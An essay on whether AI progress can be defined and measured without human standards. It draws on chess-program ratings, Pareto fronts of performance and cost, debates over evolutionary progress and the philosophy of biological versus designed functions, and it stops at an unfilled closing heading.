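# Defining and measuring progress in AI systems without human standards

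## What does it mean to say that an AI system has progressed?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means the improvement of AI systems over time. Researchers usually report it as a rising score on a test, and most such tests depend on people, who wrote the exam questions, invented the game or set the score to beat. A standard of improvement that refers to human performance, human tasks or human values is anthropocentric. Whether one AI system can be more advanced than another by any other kind of standard is an open question, partly because even anthropocentric standards are not well established. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, point out that intelligence is hard to define and measure in humans, and harder still in machines. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) still found no satisfactory measure of the field's aggregate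 progress in the literature.

### Direction and improvement

A claim of progress combines a descriptive claim, that something changed in a direction, with an evaluative one, that the change was an improvement. CARTA's *Human Evolution and Progress*, an entry from a research centre on human origins, applies this analysis to living things, and De Cesare (2026), in *Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory*, shortens it to "change towards the better". *Science and Progress* turns it into a procedure in which one orders items by an objective feature, then decides which end of the order counts as better. That decision cannot be made by measurement. In CARTA's example, bacteria rank above human beings in self-sufficiency because they synthesise all their own components, while human beings depend on other organisms. Biologists still dispute whether evolution shows progress, and Shanahan (2012),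 in *Evolutionary Progress*, thinks that careful definitions of "direction" and "improvement" would settle much of the dispute.

Stockfish is an open-source chess program that has been in development since 2008. Arntzenius, Hagen and Straver, in *Stockfish energy consumption analysis*, ran its major releases on one laptop and recorded the energy the laptop used for the same scripted search task. Version 1 used notably little energy, and the other early releases showed no trend, but energy use rose sharply after version 11. Version 12 also introduced a neural network to judge positions, and its playing strength jumped, according to a public rating list based on games run on other machines. If energy were the only standard, version 1 would be the best release. Moving from version 11 to version 12 makes the program better for a tournament player but worse for someone who wants to analyse games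 on a laptop battery, so the two can accept every measurement and still disagree about whether the change was progress.

*Understanding scientific progress* (Dellsén, 2021) distinguishes progress on a given scientific topic from overall progress, which it treats as the sum of gains and losses across topics. Applied to AI, this distinction makes Stockfish 12 progress in playing strength and regress in energy use. To add the two up, we have to say how much of one is worth how much of the other.

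Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, write the simplest version of that sum as

$$U = B(\psi) - \sum_x C_x(r_x)$$

where ψ is the system's performance, B(ψ) is the benefit a user draws from it, r_x is the amount of resource x that the system consumes (data, computing, human labour and so on), and C_x is what that amount costs the user. Figures from Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, show how it works. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, a rating calculated from results, in which a lead of 200 points means that the stronger side can expect about three quarters of the points on offer. Braun's program rated 3,114 when it ran 10,000 searches per move, a search being one trial run down the tree of possible moves, and 3,251 when it ran 100,000. Suppose a user values each rating point at b and pays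 c for each search per move. The deeper setting is better for that user if 137b is greater than 90,000c, which is to say if a rating point is worth more than about 657 searches. Nothing in chess fixes that exchange rate.

One AI system can be better than another without anyone having to decide how much a gain on one dimension is worth against a loss on another. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero plays the board game Go better than the company's earlier program AlphaGo Fan, uses less computing and learns without any human games. On the dimensions that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues could compare, it is therefore the better system for any user. They call the set of systems that no rival beats in this way the Pareto front, and they count an advance as progress if it pushes the front outward. The method can't rank two systems when each is better on a different dimension, which they say happens frequently.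 The result also depends on which dimensions are included. AlphaZero, a successor that plays chess and shogi as well as Go, was not on their front, but they still call it a breakthrough because of its generality. Each added dimension makes clear rankings rarer, since the better system has to stay ahead on that one too. Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by considering few dimensions. *Green AI* (2019) surveyed conference papers and found that AI papers tended to aim at accuracy, with only 10 to 20 per cent at two large conferences arguing for a gain in efficiency.

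Defining progress doesn't require a final goal. Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* argues that science probably has no aim, and that it doesn't follow that debates about scientific progress are misguided. A standard of progress has to determine which of two states is better, but it doesn't have to specify an end state.

### What it is that progresses

The word "progress" applies to one agent as it learns, to a series of models, and to a whole population of systems, and evidence of progress in one of these is not evidence of progress in the others.

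Braun's program is an example of a single learner. It started from random settings and played against itself for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors, reaching a rating of roughly 2,400 with a small allowance of 64 searches per move. Even with a single learner, a comparison has to specify the amount of search, because the finished network rated 1,658 with no search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, without any further training. The choice of standard also matters during training. At one stage Braun used training loss, a measure of how badly a network predicts the stored games, to decide when a larger network should replace the one in use. A candidate with a lower loss took over, but it was about 270 Elo points weaker. Its loss was lower partly because it had trained for longer on the same games. Braun now uses matches to decide whether a candidate takes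 over.

A series of models can progress without any single system changing. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year while the computing power the programs used grew by a factor of 10⁸. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 242 points, and computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in strength. Under Dellsén's distinction between what constitutes progress and what merely promotes it, better play would constitute the progress in chess, and more computing power would promote it. The 88 per cent does not reliably show how much computing power contributed, because hardware and software improved over the same decades and a correlation cannot cleanly separate their effects. Thompson and colleagues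 also cite a finding that a modern chess algorithm on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion.

A population can progress while every member stays the same. For example, deleting the weaker half of a collection of chess programs raises the average rating, although no program plays any better. Natural selection also works at the level of the population. *The selfish machine*, an online post about evolution and AI, gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary in their traits, they pass the traits on, and the traits affect survival and reproduction.

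### Where people enter a standard

People can enter a standard as its baseline, as the source of its tasks or as the source of its values.

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on a task. *AI Evaluation* (2014) uses one to grade systems as sub-human if they do worse than most humans, par-human if they do about as well, super-human if they do better than most and strong super-human if they do better than all. Only the grade "optimal", for a system that no other system can outperform, doesn't depend on a comparison with people. A current example of a human baseline is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which rates a model by how long skilled people take to do the tasks it can complete. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, object to using such baselines for machines because an IQ score only places a person within a group,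 while some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the distribution shifts whenever the technology changes. They want an absolute measure instead.

A measure of progress can drop the human baseline and still use human tasks. In the chess data of Thompson and colleagues, the ratings up to 2006 come from games between computers and humans. Later ratings come from a championship between computers, because the programs had become too strong for people. No human performance enters those later games, but chess is still a game that people invented and want to see played well. Human tasks can also carry a hidden bias. Rats, as Legg and Hutter mention, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so an examiner who relies on sight may underrate them. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) similarly argues that incidental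 features of a test can lower a language model's performance and hide its competence, so a failure is only provisional evidence of inability. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defends a human frame of reference as necessary. It grants that very different intelligences could exist and have value, but holds that researchers can currently make meaningful assessments only within the scope of human-relevant tasks.

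Values determine which outcomes count as good. *Futures that benchmark-driven AI cannot see* argues that whether machines can behave intelligently is a question about the world, with an answer that doesn't depend on who evaluates them, but that people have to deliberate to work out the criteria for whether machines are safe or aligned (roughly, whether they act as people intend). The contrast is real but perhaps less sharp than that, because even when the result of a chess game is a fact, the worth of winning is not the same kind of fact.

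In practice, people can play one of these roles without playing the others. Programs that predict how proteins fold are scored from 0 to 100 on how closely the predicted shape matches the real molecule. Chemistry determines the right answer, and the score involves no comparison with human skill, but people still chose the task, largely because they want new drugs. *Intelligence Per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "intelligence per watt" as a measure of efficiency. This measure is less physical than it looks, because the watts have nothing to do with people but the useful work consists of answering chat and reasoning queries.

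A standard is not anthropocentric merely because a person wrote it. People defined the joule, but the number of joules a processor uses does not depend on what people can do, what they want done or what they think is good. If human authorship were enough to make a standard anthropocentric, every standard would be, including those in physics, and there would be no point in asking whether any particular standard was anthropocentric.

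### Adaptation and capability

An agent is a system that acts on what it observes, and its environment is everything that responds to those actions. Legg and Hutter add a reward, a number the agent receives from the environment as a measure of how well it is doing. In their example, the agent is a player who guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The environment is the coins and the payout rule. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so always guessing "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round and always guessing "two" earns 25. If both coins have the same bias and land heads more than two times in three, "two" becomes the better guess, and an agent that learns will switch to it. The agent's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect there. Since the environment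 determines what earns reward, whoever designs the environment sets the goal.

Organisms have no such designer. Biologists speak instead of fitness, the expected success of an organism in surviving and reproducing in a given environment, and of adaptation, which can mean either the process by which a system comes to fit its environment or a trait produced by that process. Capability is what a system can achieve across the goals it might have. Fitness and capability can differ widely. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

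Under adaptation-based measures, which are modelled on biology, one system is more advanced than another if it fits its environment better or adapts to a new one faster. These measures are attractive because natural selection does not depend on anyone's opinion of the organisms being selected. De Cesare argues that evolutionary theory allows for improvement in this sense, at least at a local scale. Psychologists have also long used the idea, and several of the definitions of human intelligence that Legg and Hutter collected amount to the ability to adapt to new situations. However, such a measure is always relative to an environment, and for an artificial system someone usually has to specify that environment.

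Capability-based measures, which come from computer science, assess how many goals a system could achieve and how well, without specifying what it is trying to do. Legg and Hutter, for example, informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By this definition, a program that plays only chess scores low however well it plays, and human tasks get no special status. These measures still need a way to weigh goals against each other, because a system that does better on some will usually do worse on others.

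Natural selection preserved hearts because they pump blood, so a heart that pumps badly fails by a standard that no person set. A chess program's goal is to win because a programmer specified that goal. If the programmer had specified losing, the moves that help it win would count as failures, and nothing in the program's own history would determine which goal was right.

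## Can evolution supply a standard of progress without human values?

Natural selection sorted organisms by survival and reproduction long before humans existed, so some biologists have looked to evolution for a standard of progress that doesn't depend on human preferences. Critics dispute whether selection moves life in any lasting direction, and whether moving in that direction would count as an improvement.

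### The proposed standards

Charles Darwin expected selection itself to produce improvement. In a passage quoted in *Values in evolutionary biology* (De Cesare, 2022), he reasoned that more recent forms must in one sense be "higher" than older ones, since each new species arose by having some advantage over others in the struggle for life. In this sense, a form is higher if it displaces another, which can be determined without a human judge. Darwin did not keep to this sense. The economist Amartya Sen (1992), in the *London Review of Books*, points to the end of *On the Origin of Species*, where Darwin predicted that all bodily and mental endowments "will tend to progress towards perfection" and called the production of the higher animals the most exalted object we can conceive, although a form can displace its rivals without being exalted.

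Julian Huxley's *Evolution in Action* (1953) used mechanical efficiency instead. His examples, as Sen reports them, were the increasing speed of horses and the improving ability of their teeth to grind food. A biologist can estimate both without judging whether fast horses are good. The standard works well for comparing horses with earlier horses, but it is much less clear how to use it to compare a horse with an oyster, which has no use for speed. Huxley also did not think people could learn from evolution what to aim at. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, quotes his 1936 remark that any purpose we find in evolution is "only an apparent purpose", and that people must formulate a purpose for their future themselves.

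The biologist Francisco Ayala distinguished several kinds of progress. According to CARTA's summary of his view, progress is uniform if the direction of change is continuous, and general or particular depending on how much of the history of life it covers. Net progress requires only that later organisms be better on average than earlier ones. If horses became faster overall but slowed down for some generations, their progress in speed would be net and particular. Ayala thought that many particular forms of net progress had occurred. He considered the ability to obtain and process information about the environment one of the most meaningful criteria of progress. In many-celled animals this ability depends on the nervous system, and he judged it to be highest in humans.

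*Science and Progress* finds information processing a more promising criterion than the amount of genetic information or the expansion of life. The amount of genetic information is hard to define, and the size of an organism's genome does not track its complexity. The expansion of life into every available space is easier to observe, but more living matter is not always better, as human overpopulation shows. However, people may have chosen information processing because it ranks them highest. Underground bacteria may weigh about as much as everything alive on the surface, so a standard based on biomass would favor them instead. *Science and Progress* calls the charge of bias far-fetched, but concludes that anyone who places human beings at the peak of evolution must first justify the criterion. Moya and Latorre (2024), in *Francisco J. Ayala: Testing his Ideas on Biological Progress*, propose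 to test Ayala's ideas on the complexity of genomes, a trait less flattering to humans.

*Human chauvinism* (Dawkins, 1997), a review of Stephen Jay Gould's *Full House*, defines progress in a way that gives people no special place. A lineage progresses if it accumulates features that help adapt it to its own way of life. The comparison stays within one lineage over short to medium timescales. *Silvia De Cesare, Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory* (Gatti, 2026) explains that it relies on "engineering criteria" for a specific property. *The idea of organic progress and evolutionary theory* (De Cesare, 2020) connects such improvement with Dawkins's notion of an arms race, which treats organic traits much like pieces of technology. If predators evolve stronger jaws, for example, thicker shells become more useful to their prey, and thicker shells then make still stronger jaws useful to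 the predators.

Geerat Vermeij's *Evolution and Escalation* (1987) made a larger claim of the same type, that the biological surroundings within a given habitat have become more rigorous over long periods. Vermeij called this process escalation. Modern organisms would then cope better than ancient ones with a variety of environments, including some they do not live in.

### Local and changing environments

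George C. Williams objected in 1966 that the theory of natural selection gives no reason to expect cumulative progress of any kind. Gould made the same objection in 2002, arguing that the theory covers only adaptation to local environments, which keep changing. Desmond's *The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress* repeats Gould's example of the woolly mammoth, which was better adapted to the cold than a modern elephant is but was not a better elephant in general. Seas advance and retreat, and the weather turns colder and then hotter, so a lineage that adapts to these changes will keep changing direction too.

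The objection can hold even if some proposed trends are real. Suppose the ability to process information has helped organisms in most environments so far. That would be a fact about the environments that happened to occur, and if unchanging environments became common, selection would work against the ability. Desmond calls this the groundedness problem, because the way selection works doesn't by itself explain the trend.

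Dawkins's definition largely avoids this objection, since a lineage can keep improving as long as it faces the same problem in its environment. Vermeij's account is more vulnerable to it. If surroundings have become more rigorous, organisms should have become better at living in rigorous surroundings, but Sen points out that they need not do better in milder ones or in still harsher ones. Sen also doubts that everything that happened during evolution can be credited to it. Humans exist partly because something killed the dinosaurs, probably an asteroid impact, and an asteroid impact is not a product of selection.

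### Spread away from a lower limit

Gould accepted that the most complex organisms have become more complex over time, but denied that selection had to be the cause. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* describes how he compared this trend to the path of a drunkard who staggers at random along a pavement with the wall of a bar on one side. The drunkard can't pass through the wall, so he tends to end up further from it, although he has no inclination to go that way.

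Applied to life, the argument starts from the premise that the first organisms were about as simple as a living thing can be. After that, each lineage is as likely to become simpler as more complex, unless it is already at the lower limit. For example, 16 lineages might all start at level 0, the lowest level of complexity. In each period, half of the lineages at every level move up one level, and the other half move down one, or stay put if they are at level 0.

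| Periods elapsed | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.19 |

After four periods, the highest level has risen from 0 to 4 and the average has also risen, but level 0 is still the most common. Gould saw the history of life in much the same way, with bacteria always the most common form and complex organisms making up a thin tail. If the number of lineages also grows, the tail will tend to get longer, because there are more chances for one of them to become very complex by chance alone. A rise in maximum complexity therefore does not by itself show that complexity is an advantage.

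*Beyond the Second Law* (2025) objects that there are many ways of being complex, so a single scale with a lower limit misrepresents them. This complicates Gould's picture more than it refutes it, since lineages could spread away from a lower limit along several dimensions at once. A more useful check is to look at lineages already well above the limit. Biologists call Gould's kind of trend passive. If the trend is passive, increases and decreases in complexity should be equally common in those lineages, whereas in a driven trend increases should outnumber decreases.

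Such checks have given mixed results. According to Desmond, studies by Daniel McShea found no evidence of a driven trend at the largest scale. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (2019) examined the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives, and rejected both a random walk and a steady long-term push upward as explanations of their growing complexity. In the models that fitted best, complexity settled around several different optimum levels. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (2026) reports that biologists still have no consensus on why maximum complexity has risen. Gould's argument is a sound warning about what a rising maximum can prove, but it hasn't been shown to describe how complexity actually evolved.

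Desmond thinks that even the warning rests on too many assumptions. In the random walk, complexity must be as likely to rise as to fall, like the toss of a fair coin, and these changes must happen often enough to produce a visible trend within the history of life. Blind changes in genes could not meet these conditions. An organism with 1,000 genes, each in two versions, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰¹ (Desmond gives 10³¹⁶, an error that doesn't affect the argument). Lineages that sampled these combinations at random would almost never reach a higher level of complexity. Something has to guide the small changes, and selection is one of the main candidates. Gould's account then depends on the assumption that environments favouring complexity have been about as common as environments disfavouring it, and nobody knows whether they have.

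This reply means that the random walk can't be assumed as the default explanation, but it does not show that selection pushed complexity upward. Gould's defenders could also hypothesize that complexity was equally likely to rise or fall in particular groups, and test this case by case as the study of backbones did.

### Environmental change as a resource

Desmond then proposes a trend that selection would produce regardless of the order in which environments occurred. Organisms can adapt to patterns of environmental change as well as to fixed conditions, whereas Gould treated such change as a source of randomness. Migratory birds are adapted to the seasons, so the environment that matters to them spans months and long distances. Bryozoans, small aquatic animals that live in colonies, grow defences in response to predators. These defences help only if the number of predators changes within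 the animals' lifespan but slowly enough for them to react.

Desmond argues that every environment contains patterns of variation that no organism yet exploits, because there would be no life in a world without differences in energy or chemistry. Organisms also add new patterns, since one bacterium's waste is another's food and prey make predation possible. Organisms compete for limited resources, and a lineage that comes to exploit an unused pattern escapes some of the competition. Migratory birds, for example, can enter a habitat during a temporary glut of food without having to outcompete the residents. Over time, life as a whole should exploit more and more of the variation around it. This trend does not depend on how often environments favour the abilities needed to exploit variation, because a lineage that loses them creates an opening for others, as plants did for grazing animals when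 they lost the ability to move. Hahlweg (1991), in *On the Notion of Evolutionary Progress*, had already suggested that evolution improves the ability to stay alive in increasingly varied environments.

The argument depends on two idealisations. The first is that environments are effectively random over geological time, so the trend cannot be the result of a lucky run of them. The second is that no permanent constraint on genes or body plans blocks selection, which Desmond concedes may well be false. His measure is the number of patterns to which an organism can respond adaptively. Octopuses and other cephalopods, which see sharp images and can feel the texture of a surface, therefore rank above clams and other bivalves, which at best form crude images. There may be no way to rank a deep-sea angler fish against a mole, because they respond to such different patterns.

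If the argument works, it answers Williams and Gould on their own terms, by finding a reason for a trend in how selection operates. Desmond claims only that the search for such a reason is worthwhile, not that he has fully rehabilitated evolutionary progress. The trend itself remains untested. To look for it in fossils, researchers would need a visible proxy for the ability, perhaps body size. Ecological success would be a poor proxy, because sloths survive by saving energy and yet make up a quarter of the mammalian biomass in jungle habitats. Calling the trend a product of selection is also somewhat strained, since Desmond describes the move into a new niche as not directly selective. Finally, the measure only orders organisms and does not explain why responding to more patterns should count as better.

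### Where the word "better" comes from

The philosopher Elliott Sober defined progress as "directional change + values". On this view, biology can supply the direction but not the values. Desmond replies that selection is a competitive process that produces adaptation, so its winners are better by the "preferences" of selection rather than by any human preference.

McShea accepts that nature can be said to "value" whatever evolution tends to promote, but only as a metaphor. Without selection, accidental differences tend to accumulate among individuals and among the parts within each individual, so evolution promotes diversity and complexity as well as fitness. These can conflict with fitness. A species might be prone to extinction because it is complex, and the metaphor does not determine whether to call it successful.

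McShea also describes a species that expands by using resources wastefully and destroying its competitors until it has depleted its environment. Many people would hesitate to call it a success even if it survived. Their hesitation comes from values unrelated to the process that favoured the species. He adds that even if nature had real values, logic would not require us to share them.

De Cesare nevertheless argues, in her March 2026 book, that biologists can use the word "better" literally. She builds on Alexander Rosenberg and McShea's distinction between instrumental and intrinsic value. An electron microscope is better than a light microscope for seeing very small details, whether or not anyone ought to look at them. Similarly, a thick coat is good for keeping a polar bear warm, and warmth is good for its survival and reproduction. Biologists don't claim, beyond this, that the survival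 of polar bears is good in itself. Once we specify a criterion such as speed or cost, we can test which of two things is instrumentally better.

De Cesare calls this kind of value "organic value" and derives it from the functions of traits, where a trait's function is the effect for which selection preserved it. As Gatti describes the account, a descendant's trait improves on its ancestor's if it performs the same function better, provided that the environmental problem it addresses has stayed roughly constant and other things are equal. Some fossil shells and the swimming limbs of seals appear to meet these conditions. So do the bacteria in a long-running laboratory experiment with *Escherichia coli*, whose descendants grow faster than their ancestors and use resources more efficiently.

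The conditions keep the claim narrow. De Cesare mentions in her 2022 paper that a thick shell that protects a clam in one environment can be a burden in another. The account also does not add up gains and losses across an organism's traits. For the history of life as a whole, she offers only a tentative candidate, evolvability, which she understands as a disposition to cope with a changing environment. Gatti sees a tension here, because fine adjustment to one environment and readiness for change are different goods and may conflict.

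His main objection is that the account may presuppose what it sets out to justify. Selection explains why a trait exists, but that doesn't make a more efficient trait more valuable. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll, for example, regarded successive forms of life as different perfect adaptations, with no improvement from one to the next. The objection is strong against any claim that later organisms are better organisms, but weaker against the claim that one shell keeps predators out better than another, which is true or false whatever anyone values. De Cesare's account also doesn't claim that survival and reproduction have intrinsic value.

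### Sen's critique of fitness

Sen accepts natural selection as an explanation of how evolution works but objects to using it as a measure of progress, which in practice means ranking species or genotypes by fitness. That ranking has problems even apart from questions of value.

If genotype x does better than genotype y in a cold environment, but y does better than x in a warm one, neither is fitter overall. If a genotype z does worse than x in both environments, we can discard it, but x and y remain unranked. Fitness may also be intransitive, so that x beats y and y beats z but x does not beat z, as can happen with three tennis players or three game-playing programs. Sen thinks this is most likely when several groups compete at once and each affects how the others fare. Biologists often call a genotype optimal if it outmatches all its rivals. Sen prefers the weaker idea of a maximal option,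 one that no rival outmatches. This makes fitness coherent but leaves some genotypes unranked.

Fitness can be hard to measure even in a single environment. De Cesare, citing Rosenberg and McShea, writes that biologists sometimes measure it better by counting grandchildren instead of offspring, or by counting only the females, and that the right count depends on the environment.

Anyone who claims progress also has to specify what the winners are being compared with. If we compare them with earlier species, the environments differ, so success in each period shows only an advantage in that period's conditions. If we compare them with possible rivals in the same environment, the result depends on which rivals happened to exist. Accidents and limits on how bodies can develop kept some from ever appearing. Sen mentions Gilgamesh and Achilles, superhuman heroes who may not have been feasible creatures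 but who remind us that fitter beings than ourselves might have evolved. The comparison supports at most a claim of local optimality, or success against a limited set of alternatives.

Even if all these difficulties were solved, Sen would still ask why success in surviving and reproducing should count as an achievement. Male primates that fight over females have larger canine teeth than males of monogamous species, and the teeth presumably help them to reproduce, but we need not admire large canines. In his most forceful example, a group of people kept in inhuman conditions by tyrants evolves over generations into useful slaves who survive stubbornly and reproduce very fast. By the criterion of fitness, this is progress. Sen takes it as obvious that we need not accept that conclusion, and notes that we impose much the same arrangement on the animals we eat.

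The example of the slaves is consistent with De Cesare's account, which implies only that their traits have become better for survival and reproduction in captivity. It is a much bigger problem for anyone who takes higher fitness to be progress without qualification. Sen observes that natural selection promotes the things we value only where they coincide with reproduction. It has little effect on how long an individual lives after reproducing, and even less on how good that life is.

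Sen rejects as a non sequitur the objection that we cannot use our values to judge evolution because evolution produced them. Colour vision may have evolved because it helped our ancestors find prey and avoid predators, but we can also use it to enjoy a painting by Cézanne. Evolution also has not made us approve of everything it produced. For example, we think pain is bad even though it is a useful signal.

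Sen instead judges progress by the quality of the lives that beings can lead. Darwin's view focuses on the characteristics of a species, but quality of life also depends on circumstances, which people can change. If the ozone layer thinned, selection might eventually favour people who tolerate radiation better. A standard based on fitness could count that as an improvement, while one based on quality of life would give us a reason to protect the ozone layer and the people already here. Sen sees the same neglect of circumstances in the eugenics movement, which tried to improve human stock, and in the opposite approach of leaving everything to nature.

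People can be subject to selection without approving of its results. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer, wrote to the *London Review of Books* in January 1993 that people cannot choose to take Darwinism in moderation. He argued that selection operates wherever copies of information vary and the variations affect their chances of being copied again, and that we have not evolved the ability to escape it. He is right that we cannot escape selection, but that does not answer Sen's question of what counts as an improvement.

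Sen admits that his own standard is hard to free from anthropocentrism, because we cannot judge the lives of other animals as we judge human lives, and because humans do the judging. He does not think this gives the Darwinian view much of an advantage, since calling some species "higher" or "most beautiful" is a human judgement too. We can replace such judgements with a measure of reproductive success, counting survivors and descendants, but anyone who measures progress this way must accept the slaves as an example of progress.

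## Why do designed goals lack the benchmark that selected goals have?

A simple argument extends to AI systems in general the contrast between a heart, which can fail by a standard that no person set, and a chess program, whose goal a programmer chose:

1. A trait's function is the effect for which selection preserved it.
2. Which effect that was, and whether the trait still produces it, are facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion.
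3. An artefact's function is whatever its designer intended it to do.
4. Designers intend different things, so the same artefacts can rank differently depending on whose intention supplies the standard.
5. AI systems are artefacts, and selection did not give them their goals.

If all this is true, an AI system's success measures only how well it serves its designer, and AI has no standard of failure like the heart's. The claims about hearts and artefacts hold up fairly well. The claim that selection plays no part in AI is doubtful because training resembles selection, and the conclusion is weaker than it first appears.

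### Functions that come from selection

The claim about traits comes from the selected-effects theory of function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing has the function Z if it is there because it does Z and Z results from its being there. He meant this to cover both organs and artefacts. In the 1980s Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explained the "because" in terms of natural selection.

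The philosopher Justin Garson, who defended a broader version of the theory in 2024, illustrates it with zebras. Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. This is puzzling because deterring flies is an effect of the stripes and so can't have caused them. On this theory, the explanation is about earlier zebras. Stripes kept flies off them, so they left more offspring than stripeless zebras did, which is part of the reason zebras have stripes now.

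The same history makes it possible for a trait to fail. A trait keeps its function even when it can no longer perform it, because its past determines what it is for, so a heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping blood. A heart also makes a sound, but selection did not preserve hearts for their sound, so a silent heart that pumped well would not be defective. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on how AI outputs could have meaning, discusses Donald Davidson's Swampman, an imagined molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that forms by accident. The theory depends so strictly on history that Swampman's heart, though it would pump as well as anyone's, would have no selected function and could not malfunction if it stopped.

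Garson argues that functions do not depend on anyone's values. Whether attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a dysfunction, for example, depends in his view on how the underlying traits evolved, not on what society finds convenient. He applies this even where minds did the selecting, as when animals choose their mates. The animals' preferences help explain why a trait spread, but once it has spread, its function is a fact about that history.

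However, selection doesn't always supply a single standard. Garson holds that learning can create functions, as evolution does, so the brain's reward system might have an evolved function of pursuing food and sex and a learned function of pursuing cocaine at their expense. Selection can also favour a trait at one level and disfavour it at another. In water striders, it may favour sexually aggressive individuals but disfavour groups that contain many of them. Even if we accept all the facts about such a trait, we still have two standards for judging it.

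### Functions that come from designers

Philosophers commonly define an artefact by its purpose. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) quotes one such definition, "objects intentionally made to serve a given purpose". In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996, first published in 1969), Simon writes that fulfilling a purpose involves the purpose itself, the character of the artefact and the environment in which it operates. In his example, a clock that withstands buffeting will serve as a ship's chronometer, and one that doesn't can go on the mantelpiece at home.

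Organisms also depend on their environment, as Sen's two genotypes did. But once we specify the environment, selection favours whatever leaves more descendants there, while an artefact in the same environment can have any purpose a designer gives it.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), had already made the point more generally. *Principles of the Self-Organizing System* (Ashby, 1962) argued that an organisation is good only relative to an environment and a goal. Ashby also denied that a machine can organise itself, if that means changing from bad behaviour to good. In passages that *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes, he explains that a machine can only appear to do this, and only when it is coupled to another machine. A learning program fits his description if we count whatever computes its reward as the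 other machine, because the program changes its own behaviour but something outside it determines which changes are improvements.

We can see how a ranking depends on the designer from a puzzle in Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*. A program slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. Its utility function, the rule that scores each outcome, gives 100 points for a solved grid and deducts one point per move. Suppose that one solver succeeds on 90 per cent of grids and always stops after 10 moves, while a second solver succeeds on every grid but takes 30 moves. If each move costs c points, their average scores are

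$$U_1 = 90 - 10c \qquad U_2 = 100 - 30c$$

The first solver wins by 80 to 70 if the penalty is one point per move, but the second wins by 94 to 88 if it is a fifth of a point. They tie at half a point, and nothing in the puzzle is a reason for a designer to set the penalty above or below that.

Designers do not always decide what an artefact is for. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which discusses whether laws are artefacts, distinguishes an artefact's design function from its use function and explains that the use can become its proper function over time. A failed chronometer that keeps good time on a mantelpiece for fifty years has arguably become a household clock. The claim about designers therefore needs correcting, but the argument largely stands, because users are also people and so the artefact's purpose still comes from people.

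An artefact's own workings can't replace its designer or user as a source of standards. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) points out that an artefact can malfunction relative to what its makers intended while operating according to its actual structure. When a program crashes because of a bug, for instance, the computer has usually executed the code exactly as written.

### Accidental design

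Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, describes the contrast from an engineer's point of view, comparing natural selection to a contract that required only an advantage over rivals. The cheetah's ancestors might have gained that advantage through stealth or a different metabolism instead of speed, so we can say only afterwards that the design was "for speed". He calls this accidental design, as opposed to the deliberate design of an engineer who knows in advance what the product must do.

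Genetic algorithms fall between the two. They imitate evolution by varying a population of candidate solutions and copying the ones that score best. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, explain that fitness criteria are implicit in nature, whereas most genetic algorithms make them explicit in a fitness function. They compare this function to the reward or loss in other kinds of machine learning.

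Toffoli asks what it would take to evolve a camera in this way. Although the fitness function in theory only has to specify what a camera should do, in practice it also has to reward the intermediate steps in a suitable order, or the program will never produce a camera. It also has to reject objects that look like cameras but don't work. Anyone who can write such a function already knows a lot about how to build a camera.

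Nature can do without these instructions partly because its standard changes. If an environment changes very slowly, species adjust without much innovation, and if it changes too suddenly, they die out. Toffoli thinks most evolutionary change happens when organisms are a large part of one another's environment. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more sunlight and leaves more offspring. The whole population becomes taller, so the next successful tree has to be taller still. The standard rises about as fast as the trees can meet it. An engineer's client usually wants a fixed target, because they are paying for a product that meets stated needs.

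Selection provides a benchmark only after it has produced the trait being judged. A slow cheetah fails by a standard that exists because its ancestors survived by running, but nobody could have used that standard before there were fast cheetahs. A designer's standard is available from the start, so people can use it to direct the work as well as to judge the result.

### Can a designed system change its own standard?

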